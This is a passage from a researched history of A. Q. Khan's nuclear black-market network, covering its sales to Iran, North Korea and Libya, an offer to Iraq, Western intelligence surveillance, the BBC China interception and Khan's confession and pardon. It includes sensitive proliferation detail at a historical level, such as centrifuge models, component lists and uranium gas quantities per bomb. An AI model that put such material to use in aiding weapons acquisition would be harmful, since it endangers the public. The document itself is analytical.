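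Iran gave this explanation only after several others had failed. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), officials claimed in February 2003 that Iranians had developed the enrichment programme themselves from published information. That month inspectors visited the centrifuge plant at Natanz. According to Corera's *The nuclear shopping-mall*, one of them, Olli Heinonen, asked his escort how Iran had done it, and the escort replied, "With information off the internet". A British inspector who had worked for Urenco in the early 1970s later recognised the machines, down to the tolerances of the parts. Iran first showed the IAEA its centrifuge drawings in October 2003.

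The best evidence that Iran's government approved the purchase is a letter from the president of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran to the prime minister, dated 28 February 1987. He wrote that the activities "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the letter on 5 March.

Corera places the first deal in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, where Iranian officials paid around $3 million for a set of designs. The only surviving record of what the sellers offered is a single handwritten page. Goldschmidt (2005), in *Statement by Deputy Director General Goldschmidt*, described it to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency. Pierre Goldschmidt was then head of its inspections. Iran had shown his staff the page in January 2005. The list on it included:

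- a dismantled sample centrifuge, with the drawings and specifications for making more
- drawings and calculations for a "complete plant"
- materials for 2,000 machines
- vacuum and electrical equipment to run them
- the means to turn enriched uranium gas back into metal and cast it.

A bomb maker needs the last item after enrichment. Iran said the middlemen had added it on their own initiative and that Iran had never asked for or received it.

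The page is weak evidence about the seller. It has no date, names, signatures or addresses, as Goldschmidt told the board in his *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting*. Iran did not give the IAEA a copy until October 2007. The inspectors then agreed that certain features dated it to 1987, but they still could not identify who had written it. The Congressional Research Service (2006) called it Khan's offer, which is very probably right, since the drawings Iran received were for Khan's machine and members of his network confirmed the dealings to the IAEA.

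Iran maintained that it took only a small part of the offer: drawings, specifications and some components of one or two dismantled centrifuges. It bought other equipment on the list directly from the manufacturers, and it showed the inspectors delivery papers for most of these purchases. The IAEA concluded in 2007 that this account of the 1987 purchase was consistent with its interviews and procurement inquiries.

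The documents included detailed drawings of the P-1's parts, assembly instructions, performance data and plans for linking machines into cascades, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005). One drawing showed six cascades of 168 machines each and a small plant of 2,000 centrifuges in the same hall. Many of the documents dated from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Pakistan was building its own plant.

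Iran also had a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, a shape used in the core of a bomb. It gave no dimensions for the pieces, so it fell well short of a weapon design. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006) called its presence in Iran "a matter of concern" but reported no sign that anyone had used it. Iran said then that it could not establish when the document had arrived, but by November 2007 it was saying that the document had come with the P-1 papers in 1987.

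Corera puts the price at $3 million, while Laufer reports figures from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a package that included help with casting uranium. The larger sums may have been the asking price for everything listed on the page, most of which Iran says it did not buy.

### Drawings without working machines

Iran's engineers could not turn the drawings into reliable centrifuges. They told the IAEA that only three researchers worked on the project from 1987 to 1993, concentrating on understanding how the machines behaved, assembling them and making parts in Iran. Iran said they did not ask the network for help in those years.

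The Pakistani government says that the P-1 shipments ran from 1989 to 1991 and then stopped, but Iran says that it received its first parts in 1987 and had no further contact with the sellers until 1993. Goldschmidt was not satisfied with Iran's version in 2005, because the network delivered similar P-1 drawings again around 1994, and he could not see why a buyer who already had them would need another set. In 2007 the IAEA said only that Iran's statements about 1987 to 1993 were "not inconsistent" with its findings, a weaker endorsement than it gave to the account of the original purchase.

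Western intelligence agencies had begun to suspect the Pakistani help by the early 1990s, but Albright and Hinderstein write that governments did little to stop it.

### The second deal

According to Iran, the network approached an Iranian company with a new offer in 1993. The head of the state's Budget and Planning Organization, who also sat on the Atomic Energy Council, heard about it, and the Atomic Energy Organization took over the negotiations. Iran told the inspectors that a "high authority" had forbidden anyone else to deal in centrifuges. Iran had previously dated the offer to about 1994, but changed the date after checking the passport of the organization's representative and finding that he had travelled on this business in August and December 1993.

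The inspectors never confirmed that the sellers approached Iran first, and key members of the network gave a different account of the events before the sale. This matters for judging Khan, because if the network sought out a customer it had not dealt with for six years, the trade grew as much because of the sellers' ambition as because of Iran's demand.

The deliveries are better established. Iran produced shipping papers for two consignments, in 1994 and 1995, containing P-1 documents and parts for 500 machines. It said no detailed list of the contents existed because of the nature of the deal. Tahir gave the Malaysian police a broadly similar account. He said that in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran, and that he moved them through Dubai on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. An Iranian paid about $3 million in UAE dirhams,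 delivered in two briefcases, and the network kept the cash in an apartment where Khan stayed when he visited Dubai.

Either Iran paid about $3 million twice, or sources have attributed one payment to both deals. Tahir's version is better supported because he described a transaction he had arranged. But he was a suspect talking to the police, and Iran has not published its financial records.

Investigators have also given two explanations of where the 500 sets of parts came from. Albright's institute traced them to Pakistan's retired machines, although he and Hinderstein later acknowledged that workshops under contract to the network might have made some of them. The IAEA concluded in 2007 that Libya had ordered most of the goods in the second deal, but that the network delivered them to Iran between 1994 and 1996. Both findings could be true, since the network could have set aside old Pakistani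 parts for Libya and then sent them to Iran. If the IAEA is right, Libya was placing orders some years before its main purchases began in 1997.

Albright and Hinderstein estimated that a plant of 500 working P-1s could make about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. Iran did not get that many working machines, because many of the parts were poor. Iranian officials met the middlemen up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about the parts and ask technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general P-2 drawings as compensation.

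Iran's account of these drawings changed as well. By 2005 it had admitted to having them, but Goldschmidt's June statement gave the date of receipt as 1994 or 1995, and Iran maintained that it had not discussed the P-2 with the middlemen between 1996 and 1999. In 2007 the IAEA reported that Iran said it had received the drawings at the 1996 Dubai meeting, which members of the network confirmed. Iran also said that it did no work on the P-2 until 2002 because it lacked the skill to make the machines.

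Iran is less likely to have received P-2 parts. Laufer's 2005 chronology lists a suspected delivery in 1994 or 1995 and treats Tahir's $3 million as the price, but the Malaysian statement mentions "used centrifuge units" without naming a model. In 2006 the IAEA had information pointing to a later delivery of P-2 parts but could not substantiate it, and by 2007 it had no credible evidence that Iran had acquired any in that period.

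By its own admission, Iran first tested a centrifuge with uranium gas in 1999, twelve years after it bought the drawings. The delay was partly due to the difficulty of the work, but Iran also had few people on the project until 1997. It then moved faster, bringing in university researchers, buying more materials abroad and looking for a site for a full plant. The technical questions that Iranian staff asked the network support the claim that they were struggling. Buying from the network gave them a tested design and someone to ask when a machine failed, neither of which was available from published sources.

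### The uranium on the parts

Physical evidence eventually tied the parts to Pakistan. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran, where Iran had tested centrifuges. To explain them, Iran had to admit that it had imported components. It said the particles must have come in on those components, because it had never enriched uranium above 1.2 per cent.

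The IAEA tested the explanation by sampling centrifuge parts in other countries, including parts of a machine that another member state had bought from the same network. In 2006 it judged that, on balance, the results tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. The Los Angeles Times (2004) had reported that the IAEA had traced the components to Pakistan and that the contamination appeared to match uranium from Pakistani plants. Some particles remained unexplained, including all the low-enriched ones.

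According to the Acronym Institute, diplomats in Vienna told reporters that Iran had also given the IAEA the names of five European middlemen and six Pakistani scientists. If the report is accurate, several of Khan's colleagues took part in the trade with Iran.

### The offer to Iraq

According to an Iraqi memo that inspectors found in 1995, Khan offered Iraq a bomb design and help in enriching uranium in late 1990, shortly after it had invaded Kuwait and the United Nations had imposed an embargo. Under the proposal, materials from Western Europe would pass through a company Khan owned in Dubai, and an intermediary would meet the Iraqis in Greece.

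The Iraqis suspected an American trap because Pakistan was a US ally. They asked for a sample of what Khan could supply, but the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the exchange. Iraqi officials told inspectors they had received nothing. The inspectors could not establish whether the memo was authentic, though Albright and Hinderstein treat the offer as real.

If the offer was real, American friendship with Pakistan did some good by making Khan look like part of a trap. The offer also included a weapon design, which Iran denied receiving. The middlemen reportedly approached Egypt and Syria too, but investigators have not established a sale to either.

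### North Korea and the missiles

Pakistan wanted a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to Indian cities, and North Korea had one to sell. The two countries began cooperating on missiles in 1992. Khan's laboratory worked on both enrichment and missiles, and it developed the Ghauri missile from North Korea's No Dong with technical help from Pyongyang. Khan started travelling to North Korea in the mid-1990s and made at least 13 visits before 2004, accompanied by military personnel from his laboratory.

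The missile trade gave Khan a reason to be in Pyongyang that Pakistan considered legitimate, and official flights on which to move cargo. This makes the nuclear trade very hard to separate from the missile trade. American satellites photographed missile parts going into a Pakistani cargo plane outside Pyongyang in the summer of 2001, but nobody has produced hard evidence of what, if anything, Pakistan sent in exchange.

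According to Laufer, Khan may have supplied North Korea with old and discarded centrifuges, drawings, technical data and depleted uranium hexafluoride, the gas left after enrichment removes some of the uranium-235. Albright and Hinderstein say the evidence "strongly suggests" that North Korea got centrifuge designs, a few sample machines and lists of suppliers. All three were writing in 2005, when North Korea still denied having a centrifuge programme. The shipments may have begun around 1997. Pakistan's government says they ended in 2001, but others believe they lasted until 2003.

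The list of suppliers may have been especially useful, as it had been for Pakistan. In April 2003 German authorities stopped a cargo of strong aluminium tubing in the Suez Canal on its way to North Korea. The tubing's dimensions suited the outer casing of a P-2, which supports the view that North Korea had the P-2 design and was buying its own materials, but doesn't show how many machines Khan had sent. That spring the State Department imposed sanctions on his laboratory for missile deals but said it lacked the evidence to do the same for nuclear ones.

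There are three accounts of why the transfers took place. The Pakistani government says that Khan acted alone. This is hard to reconcile with his military escorts, although their presence does not prove that they knew about the centrifuges.

Another theory is that the Pakistani state traded enrichment technology for missiles. Khan has claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, the army chief in the late 1990s, knew of such a deal, and several reports said Karamat secretly visited Pyongyang in December 1997. Karamat says he never went there and knew nothing about a deal. Pakistan had a plausible motive for barter because it was close to running out of foreign currency in 1996, and visits between Pakistan and North Korea increased afterwards. But the currency shortage would also explain an increase in visits that concerned only missiles.

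In the last account, North Korea bribed Pakistani officers. This rests mainly on a letter that Khan gave to the British journalist Simon Henderson and that the Washington Post reported on in July 2011. Arms Control Wonk's *The A.Q. Khan network*, a collection of posts from a specialist blog, identifies the letter's author as Jon Byong Ho, a North Korean official who handled arms deals. Jon apparently told Khan in the 1998 letter that $3 million had gone to Karamat, and asked for nuclear documents and components in return. Karamat denied this as well. Khan had earlier supplied a 2003 letter blaming generals, and he had an obvious interest in spreading the responsibility.

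The transfers could have involved both a barter between states and bribes to officers. Pakistan could also have paid for the missiles in cash while some of its officers took money to let centrifuges go. A barter would mean the transfers were government policy, while bribery would suggest that the government had lost control of its army and its laboratory. The public evidence does not settle which it was.

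### Cheaters inside the treaty

Iran and North Korea, like Iraq, belonged to the NPT when Khan dealt with them, so Pakistan, which had never signed the treaty, was supplying members that were cheating on it.

Iran told the IAEA that, apart from uranium conversion technology from China, it had failed to obtain any facilities or technology for making nuclear fuel from foreign suppliers before it turned to the black market. If so, the informal barriers around the treaty had mostly worked against Iran until Khan's network offered a way past them. The network's European members and suppliers were inside the treaty regime, so better export controls could have hindered the trade even with Pakistan outside it.

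Centrifuge purchases were also hard for inspectors to detect. The breaches the IAEA recorded against Iran in June 2003 concerned uranium that Iran had imported and used without reporting it, and the places where it had stored and processed that uranium. Boxes of aluminium centrifuge parts contained no uranium to account for, except the traces that later revealed them.

| Buyer | Dates | Goods delivered | Payment | Quality of the evidence |
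|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first deal | 1987; Pakistan dates its shipments to 1989–91 | P-1 drawings, parts of one or two machines, 15 pages on casting uranium metal | About $3 million, according to Corera | Good on the drawings, which inspectors have seen; poor on the price and on any shipments before 1993 |
| Iran, second deal | Offer in 1993, deliveries 1994–96 | P-1 drawings again, parts for about 500 P-1s, then P-2 drawings | About $3 million in cash, according to Tahir | Good on the deliveries, with shipping papers and interviews on both sides; disputed on who proposed the deal |
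| Iraq | 1990 | Nothing known | Nothing known | One memo of uncertain authenticity |
| North Korea | About 1997 to 2001 or 2003 | Probably drawings, supplier lists and a few centrifuges | Missile technology, bribes or both; disputed | Poor, with no inspection of the goods and conflicting Pakistani accounts |
| Libya | 1997 to 2003 | 20 P-1s, parts for about 200 more, two sample P-2s, further parts and a bomb design | Over $100 million, as Laufer reports | Very good, because Libya opened its programme to inspectors |

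## 1997 to 2004: Libya's order and the exposure of the network

Libya wanted to avoid the years Iran had spent learning to make centrifuges from the drawings and parts it bought. From 1995 Colonel Muammar Gaddafi's government negotiated with the Khan network for a complete enrichment plant, including the machines, the uranium gas to run through them and a workshop to make spare parts. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. An order of that size needed factories on several continents, which made the network easier for Western intelligence agencies to detect.

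Most of the detailed evidence comes from Libya, which renounced the programme in December 2003 and opened it to inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), its closing report on Libya, compares the Libyan account with shipping papers, payment records and what members of the network told inspectors.

### Khan's earlier offers

Libya had been trying to enrich uranium for years before it placed the order. Between 1978 and 1981 it bought 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger. In the early 1980s it took on a foreign centrifuge expert, who left in 1992 without producing a working machine.

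Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The Libyans turned him down because they thought the project was beyond their scientists and industry. The meeting took place three years before the offer to Iran, but after Zia had promised the Reagan administration that there would be no such transfers. The IAEA's findings do not show whether Zia knew about the meeting.

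Talks resumed in late 1989, and in January 1991 the network delivered P-1 drawings and some parts, but no complete centrifuge. Libyan officials felt they had overpaid. The United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen and received some of this equipment. Their account supports the agency's finding that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods Iran bought in the mid-1990s.

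The timeline Libya gave inspectors in December 2003 left out these dealings and dated the first contacts to 1995. Libya revised its account after members of the network told the IAEA about the omitted dealings in early 2007. Arms Control Today's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* puts the gap at about a decade. The evidence on Libya is much better than the evidence on Iran or North Korea, but it still depends partly on what the Libyans chose to mention.

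### What Libya ordered and what arrived

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive its nuclear programme, and deliveries began in June 1997. The Libyan centrifuges, which IAEA papers call L-1 and L-2, were the P-1 and P-2 models. At least one P-1 casing had been in use in the supplier country until 1987, so Khan was again selling off old stock.

The larger order followed in 2000, after the network sent two P-2s as samples. Libya asked for 5,000 and then raised the number to 10,000. A centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimate that the network had taken on making about a million parts.

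| Item | Ordered or discussed | Received by the end of 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | A first batch for learning and testing | 20 assembled machines and parts for about 200 more, in 1997 |
| P-2 centrifuges | 5,000, later 10,000 | Two samples in September 2000; large quantities of parts from December 2002, but no rotating parts |
| Uranium hexafluoride gas | 20 tonnes | About 2 tonnes, in September 2000 and February 2001 |
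| Equipment to run the P-2 cascades | A full set for 10,000 machines | Some of it; one consignment of gas-handling equipment never arrived |
| Workshop for making centrifuge parts | One | One, in late 2001 |
| Bomb design | Unknown | Papers on designing and making a weapon, in late 2001 or early 2002 |

The most important gap was the missing rotating parts. The P-2's rotor, the cylinder that spins, is made of steel that is difficult to work to the required precision. A South African firm in the network tried to make the rotors and failed. When inspectors opened the stores in January 2004, they found the P-2 parts still in their boxes, according to the IAEA's May 2004 interim report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

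Libya also lacked a supply of uranium hexafluoride gas. It had plenty of uranium ore but had never obtained the equipment to convert it. If a bomb takes 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium and the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, each bomb needs roughly 8 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride. A plant making ten bombs' worth a year would therefore need about 80 tonnes annually. The 20 tonnes under discussion would have been enough for two or three bombs. The 2 tonnes that arrived would have been enough for about a quarter of one, even if all of it had been natural uranium.

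Libya made slow progress with the machines it could run. By October 2000 it had successfully tested a single P-1, and it then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None was complete in April 2002, when it decided to move them to another site for security. By Libya's account, it never put uranium into any of them. Foreign experts had trained its engineers in subjects such as welding, power systems and gas handling, but the Libyans said nobody had given them practical training in assembling or running centrifuges.

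Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, told the Los Angeles Times (2008) that the Libyans "didn't seem very competent at this". But Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have finished the plant in four or five years if the network had kept operating, since the sellers had also promised technical help with assembling and running it. Their estimate depends on somebody solving the rotor problem, which nobody had done when the programme ended. The IAEA gave no estimate, but in its interim report it called the network "of decisive importance" to the Libyan programme.

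Laufer reports that Libya paid more than $100 million, over thirty times what Tahir said Iran had paid in the mid-1990s. Libya gave the IAEA details of its payments, but the agency's closing report does not include a total, so the $100 million figure is less certain than the quantities of equipment.

### The bomb papers

Albright and Hinderstein conclude that the weapon papers contained information Pakistan had received from China in the early 1980s. The papers included dated, handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, whom the note-takers named. Cryptic remarks in the margins ridiculed the rival programme of Munir Khan, who chaired Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, so the note-takers probably worked for A. Q. Khan.

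The papers appear to describe a warhead of about 500 kg that China had tested on a missile. It was too big for Libya's Scuds but would have fitted existing Iranian and North Korean missiles, and an aircraft could have dropped it. Iran and North Korea both denied receiving any weapon design.

Libya said it had never acted on the papers or assessed whether they were credible. IAEA inspectors called this "surprising" in a country that was putting so much effort into enrichment. But they found no sign of weapons work at the institutes, factories and universities they visited, and they concluded that Libya could not have made the components.

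### Where the uranium gas came from

Kerr's *New Details Emerge on Pakistani Networks* reports that Christopher Hill, then the US ambassador in Seoul, said publicly in March 2005 that there was evidence that Libya's uranium gas had originated in North Korea and that someone had brokered it through Pakistan, knowing it would end up in Libya. The State Department added that it had no evidence that the Pakistani government had authorised the transfer.

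If this is right, North Korea had become a supplier to another of Khan's customers. But government sources told Kerr's magazine, *Arms Control Today*, that they were sceptical. North Korea has its own natural uranium, but it was unclear whether it could make the gas. The Malaysian police had reported in 2004 that the gas was shipped from Pakistan. Their account and the American one could both be true if the gas passed through Pakistan on its way from North Korea.

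The dispute is mainly about one large cylinder, which held about 1.6 tonnes and arrived in February 2001. Two small cylinders, holding about 25 kg each, had arrived with the sample P-2s in September 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (August 2004) records that officials in the supplier's country confirmed this. One of the small cylinders held depleted uranium, which points to Pakistan's enrichment plant but does not prove where the uranium in the large cylinder came from.

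The IAEA analysed the impurities in the gas and compared them with its historical records of similar material, but found no match. By September 2008 it had traced the cylinders' route but still could not confirm their origin. The gas may have come from North Korea, but the only publicly known support for this is an unpublished US intelligence assessment.

### Who made what

Pakistan supplied the designs, the P-1s and the two sample P-2s, but most of the work on the large order took place elsewhere. The IAEA's closing report lists thirteen countries whose firms or individuals made or shipped goods for it: Germany, Italy, Japan, Liechtenstein, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. All except Pakistan belonged to the NPT.

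Dubai was the centre of the operation. Tahir organised the manufacturing and handled the money from there, and parts from the workshops passed through the city on their way to Libya.

In Malaysia, a company called Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) made stationary aluminium parts for centrifuges. It produced about 15 per cent of the components meant for Libya, but its owners seem to have been unaware of the network. The Malaysian police alleged that Urs Tinner, the son of Khan's old contact Friedrich Tinner, supervised production there.

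Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets from components imported from Europe and elsewhere. In South Africa, a firm called Tradefin Engineering built the elaborate equipment that feeds uranium gas into the cascades and draws it off. Its head, Johan Meyer, admitted to prosecutors that he had known the equipment was for an enrichment plant. Tradefin was also supposed to make the P-2 rotors but failed.

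Switzerland contributed mainly people. The Tinners were Swiss, and Swiss authorities arrested Gotthard Lerch, a German, in November 2004 on suspicion of trying to obtain centrifuge parts for Libya from South Africa. The equipment for Libya's own workshop came largely from or through Spain and Italy.

This arrangement suited the network because a firm could make its share without knowing how to build a whole centrifuge, and many of the suppliers did not know what their products were for. A customs office in any one country would have seen only a small part of the order. The weakness of the arrangement was that it relied on a small group around Khan and Tahir to place the orders, pay the firms and bring the parts together.

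### The decision to keep watching

During the 1990s, intelligence agencies picked up occasional hints that Khan was discussing nuclear sales abroad. By early 2000 they understood that these hints were related. In April Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, noted that Khan seemed to be connected to the supply of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. In September it warned that the network was preparing to mass-produce centrifuge parts. By July 2002 it had concluded that Khan's network was central to every part of the Libyan weapons programme.

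The CIA and MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, nevertheless did not move to shut the network down until 2003. In *Shopping for Bombs*, a talk about his book of the same name, Corera (2006) described a heated argument among American and British officials during these years. Some wanted to go on listening to the network because they were still learning from it. The agencies had overheard the businessmen talking about another customer, but could not identify who it was. They were also learning about North Korea's missiles from Khan's trade, which was useful to Americans planning missile defences.

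Others wanted to close the network but could not agree how. Officials considered blowing up the Malaysian factory and ruled it out. Arresting one or two middlemen would have left the others free to carry on, and arresting them all would have required a dozen governments to act on secret intelligence they might not have believed. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States also needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda, as it had needed Pakistan's help in another war in the 1980s. The attacks made it more urgent to stop a private trade in bomb technology but harder to confront the government that was protecting Khan.

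The delay gave the network time to supply Libya with nearly everything for the large plant. The sample P-2s, the uranium gas, the workshop and the thousands of boxed parts came after April 2000, as did the bomb design. In July 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee was still worried that Khan might enable his customers to build warheads, but by Libya's account the network had delivered the design papers months earlier. If the committee's assessment reflected everything the agencies knew, they had missed the network's most dangerous delivery despite watching the network closely.

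By January 2003 the committee was particularly worried about how much progress Libya might make, and the British and Americans prepared to act. Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence, as quoted in the UK government's response, described the Khan and Libyan cases as "to a greater or lesser extent success stories". Albright and Hinderstein, however, were dismayed by how poorly the non-proliferation regime had done against Khan. The two judgements are partly about different periods. The agencies did well once they understood what Khan was doing, but by then he had been selling for more than a decade.

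Waiting did little lasting harm in Libya because Gaddafi gave up the equipment before anyone could use it, but the agencies could not have counted on that in 2000. American officials had taken the same risk with Khan in the Netherlands in the 1970s, and he went on to build Pakistan's enrichment plant.

### A ship in the Mediterranean

Libya was already talking to the British and Americans when they acted. Gaddafi had been trying to repair relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely because he wanted foreign investment. According to The Washington Times (2004), his representatives met secretly with American and British officials in London over several months in 2003, and he met some of them himself that May.

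The Libyans were reluctant to disclose everything they had. In October 2003 MI6 learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. With Italian and German help, the agencies had it diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed parts made by SCOPE. Corera says the ship was held for only a few hours and the agencies kept the operation secret to avoid alerting the rest of the network. By his account, the operation was part of the talks with Libya and separate from the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for stopping suspect cargoes, though people often cite it as an early success for the initiative.

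The next morning a senior MI6 officer telephoned Musa Kusa, Libya's head of external intelligence, and asked why the shipment was on its way while the two sides were negotiating. Corera says the Libyans soon let CIA and MI6 teams inspect their sites. But he also dates the first team visit to September, before the seizure, so the seizure may have led to fuller access rather than the first access. Even then, the teams struggled to get the Libyans to admit to everything.

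On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, along with its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, said Gaddafi came clean because President George W. Bush had made clear to him how dangerous his position was. The invasion of Iraq that March probably sped up the decision, but Libya had begun seeking better relations years earlier. The seizure also left the Libyans with little reason to keep denying what the other side could now prove.

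Between late January and early March 2004 the United States removed Libya's centrifuges, their parts and other sensitive equipment. The seizure of cargo from the BBC China had been carefully planned and based on good intelligence about that one ship, but the search missed a container, which reached Libya in March. The Libyans reported it, and it too left the country.

### The confession and the pardon

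Pakistan came under pressure from both the IAEA and the United States. In September 2003, because of what inspectors had found at Natanz, the IAEA's board asked all countries to help trace Iran's purchases, a request aimed mainly at Pakistan. That autumn, in a New York hotel room, CIA director George Tenet showed President Pervez Musharraf what the agency knew about Khan. Musharraf's government still hesitated to arrest him. Early in 2004 Secretary of State Colin Powell telephoned Musharraf and, as Powell recalled later that year, told him, "We know so much about this that we're going to go public".

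On 4 February 2004 Khan spoke in English on Pakistani television. He offered his "deepest regrets and unqualified apologies" to the nation, said that an investigation had confirmed many of the reported activities, and accepted that they had begun at his behest. He said that the government had not authorised them. Musharraf conditionally pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest in Islamabad.

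Corera thinks Khan could bargain for these terms because he knew much about who else had known of his trade, and had smuggled some of the evidence out of the country. He was also so popular that handing him to the Americans or the IAEA would have ruined Musharraf politically. The pardon ended Khan's trade, but it also meant that foreign investigators could question him only in writing, through Pakistani officials, so they could not press him on the gaps in the record. These gaps included the origin of Libya's uranium gas, the goods that went to North Korea and the identity of the customer the agencies had never found.

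### Sixteen years

Libya's announcement in December 2003 brought the network into public view, sixteen years after the 1987 offer to Iran and almost twenty after Khan's first offer to the Libyans in January 1984. The agencies had a good picture of the network for only about the last three and a half of those years. Before then, they had enough hints to suspect individual deals but did not connect them.

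The trade with Iran had been fairly easy to miss because it involved drawings, two containers of used machines and a few people who met in Dubai. Libya's order needed a million parts, cylinders of uranium gas and a machine shop, all of which had to pass through customs at seaports or airports. Uranium dust also remained on the Libyan equipment, and it was consistent with parts that Pakistan sent the IAEA in 2005. Dust at Natanz had similarly helped trace Iran's machines.

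The size of the order also brought more people into the network who could inform on it. The network relied on machinists, shippers and middlemen in a dozen countries, most of whom worked for money, and an intelligence service could approach them or listen to their calls. In his talk, Corera credited the agencies' success to "good human intelligence" but named no informants. After 2003 several members of the network spoke to the police or the IAEA, and their evidence exposed the early Libyan deals.

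According to Corera, members of the network in Dubai began copying its designs onto CDs in 2002. Libya handed over two of these disks, with full sets of drawings for the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges and instructions for assembling and testing them. The IAEA's inspectors reported in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including some on weapon design, was in electronic form. Some members also had papers on casting uranium and testing weapon parts that were more up to date than the document found in Iran. The United States could ship Libya's centrifuges to Tennessee, but nobody knew how many copies of the files there were or who had them.

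## After 2004: who was responsible, who was punished and which rules changed

In his televised confession of February 2004, Khan said he had acted without the government's permission, and Pakistani governments have kept to that version since. Most people who have studied the case doubt at least part of it, but they disagree about how much his superiors knew and whether any of them gave him orders. This affects how much American policy could have achieved, because pressure on Islamabad could have stopped only the sales that the government was able to control.

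### The official version

President Musharraf maintained that Khan had sold the technology for his own profit and that none of his superiors knew. There is good evidence that Khan did profit. Soon after Musharraf took power in 1999, Pakistani investigators found that Khan owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in banks in Pakistan, Dubai and Switzerland, as Pollack (2012) reports in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*. They also suspected him of taking kickbacks from suppliers.

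Pakistan's government had acted quietly against Khan before 2004. In 2000 the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, raided a plane he had chartered to North Korea but found nothing, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*. In March 2001 Musharraf declined to renew his contract as head of the laboratory and made him a presidential adviser instead.

Musharraf later said he had removed Khan to stop him passing on more secrets. If so, he suspected the sales almost three years before Khan's confession. But the sales continued, and Libya received its workshop, the bomb papers and most of the boxed centrifuge parts after Khan lost his post.

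Musharraf also argued that most of what left Pakistan was knowledge, which nobody could have detected. But Breivik and Toft (2007), in *The A. Q. Khan network*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, point out that investigators found large quantities of hardware had been moving in and out of the country for years. Khan's laboratory had the use of cargo planes, and customs did not inspect its shipments. Breivik and Toft found it implausible that nobody senior knew, given how tightly the army guarded the programme.

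Washington accepted the official version. The State Department's spokesman said of Khan's pardon that he did not think it was "a matter for the United States to sit in judgment on". Kerr reported that American officials were still saying a year later that they had no evidence the Pakistani government was involved. They also had a reason not to investigate closely, since a finding against the Pakistani state could have triggered sanctions on an ally in the war against al-Qaeda.

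### The case against the generals

Khan gave a different account in private. On 10 December 2003, the day a Pakistani newspaper reported that the ISI had arrested managers from his laboratory, he wrote to his wife with instructions in case the government turned on him. In the letter, which Fox News later published, he said that a General Imtiaz had asked him and a colleague to give Iran centrifuge drawings, components and the addresses of suppliers. Khan wrote that Imtiaz had done so "probably with the blessings" of Benazir Bhutto, the prime minister, and General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief. For North Korea, Khan blamed General Karamat and the alleged $3 million bribe, which Karamat denies.

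Parts of the letter do not match the record well. Beg became army chief in August 1988 and Bhutto became prime minister that December, so neither held that post when Iran bought its first drawings in 1987. Both did hold their posts for part of 1989 to 1991, when Pakistan says the shipments took place. Khan did not name anyone who ordered the nuclear sales to Libya, although he complained that "they" had got him to do dirty things there too.

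Some of the evidence about Iran comes from people other than Khan. According to Breivik and Toft, Henry Rowen, a former Pentagon official, claimed that Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran without enough American support. Robert Oakley, the American ambassador, said that Beg told him in 1991 of an understanding under which Iran would pay with oil and conventional weapons. Beg called Rowen's account a lie, but he later admitted that Khan had told him about a shipment of used centrifuges to Iran and assured him they were too outdated to help much in the short run.

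Bhutto said that officers and scientists had approached her several times between 1988 and 1990 wanting to export nuclear technology, and that her policy was to forbid it. She could not enforce the policy because Beg had refused her access to Khan's laboratory.

The laboratory also advertised nuclear products in brochures at Pakistan's first international arms fair, in Karachi in November 2000. Staff at its stand said the government had approved everything on offer for export. Pakistani intelligence called the brochures fakes, but Breivik and Toft were unconvinced because the government had published announcements that it could export nuclear equipment.

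Khan is a poor witness. *The A.Q. Khan Network and its Fourth Customer* (Pollack and Perkovich, 2012) lists three stories he told his Pakistani interrogators. He first said the army had used him to sell the technology, then said middlemen in Dubai had passed on his blueprints without asking him, and finally blamed officers, middlemen and various Pakistanis who were dead or abroad.

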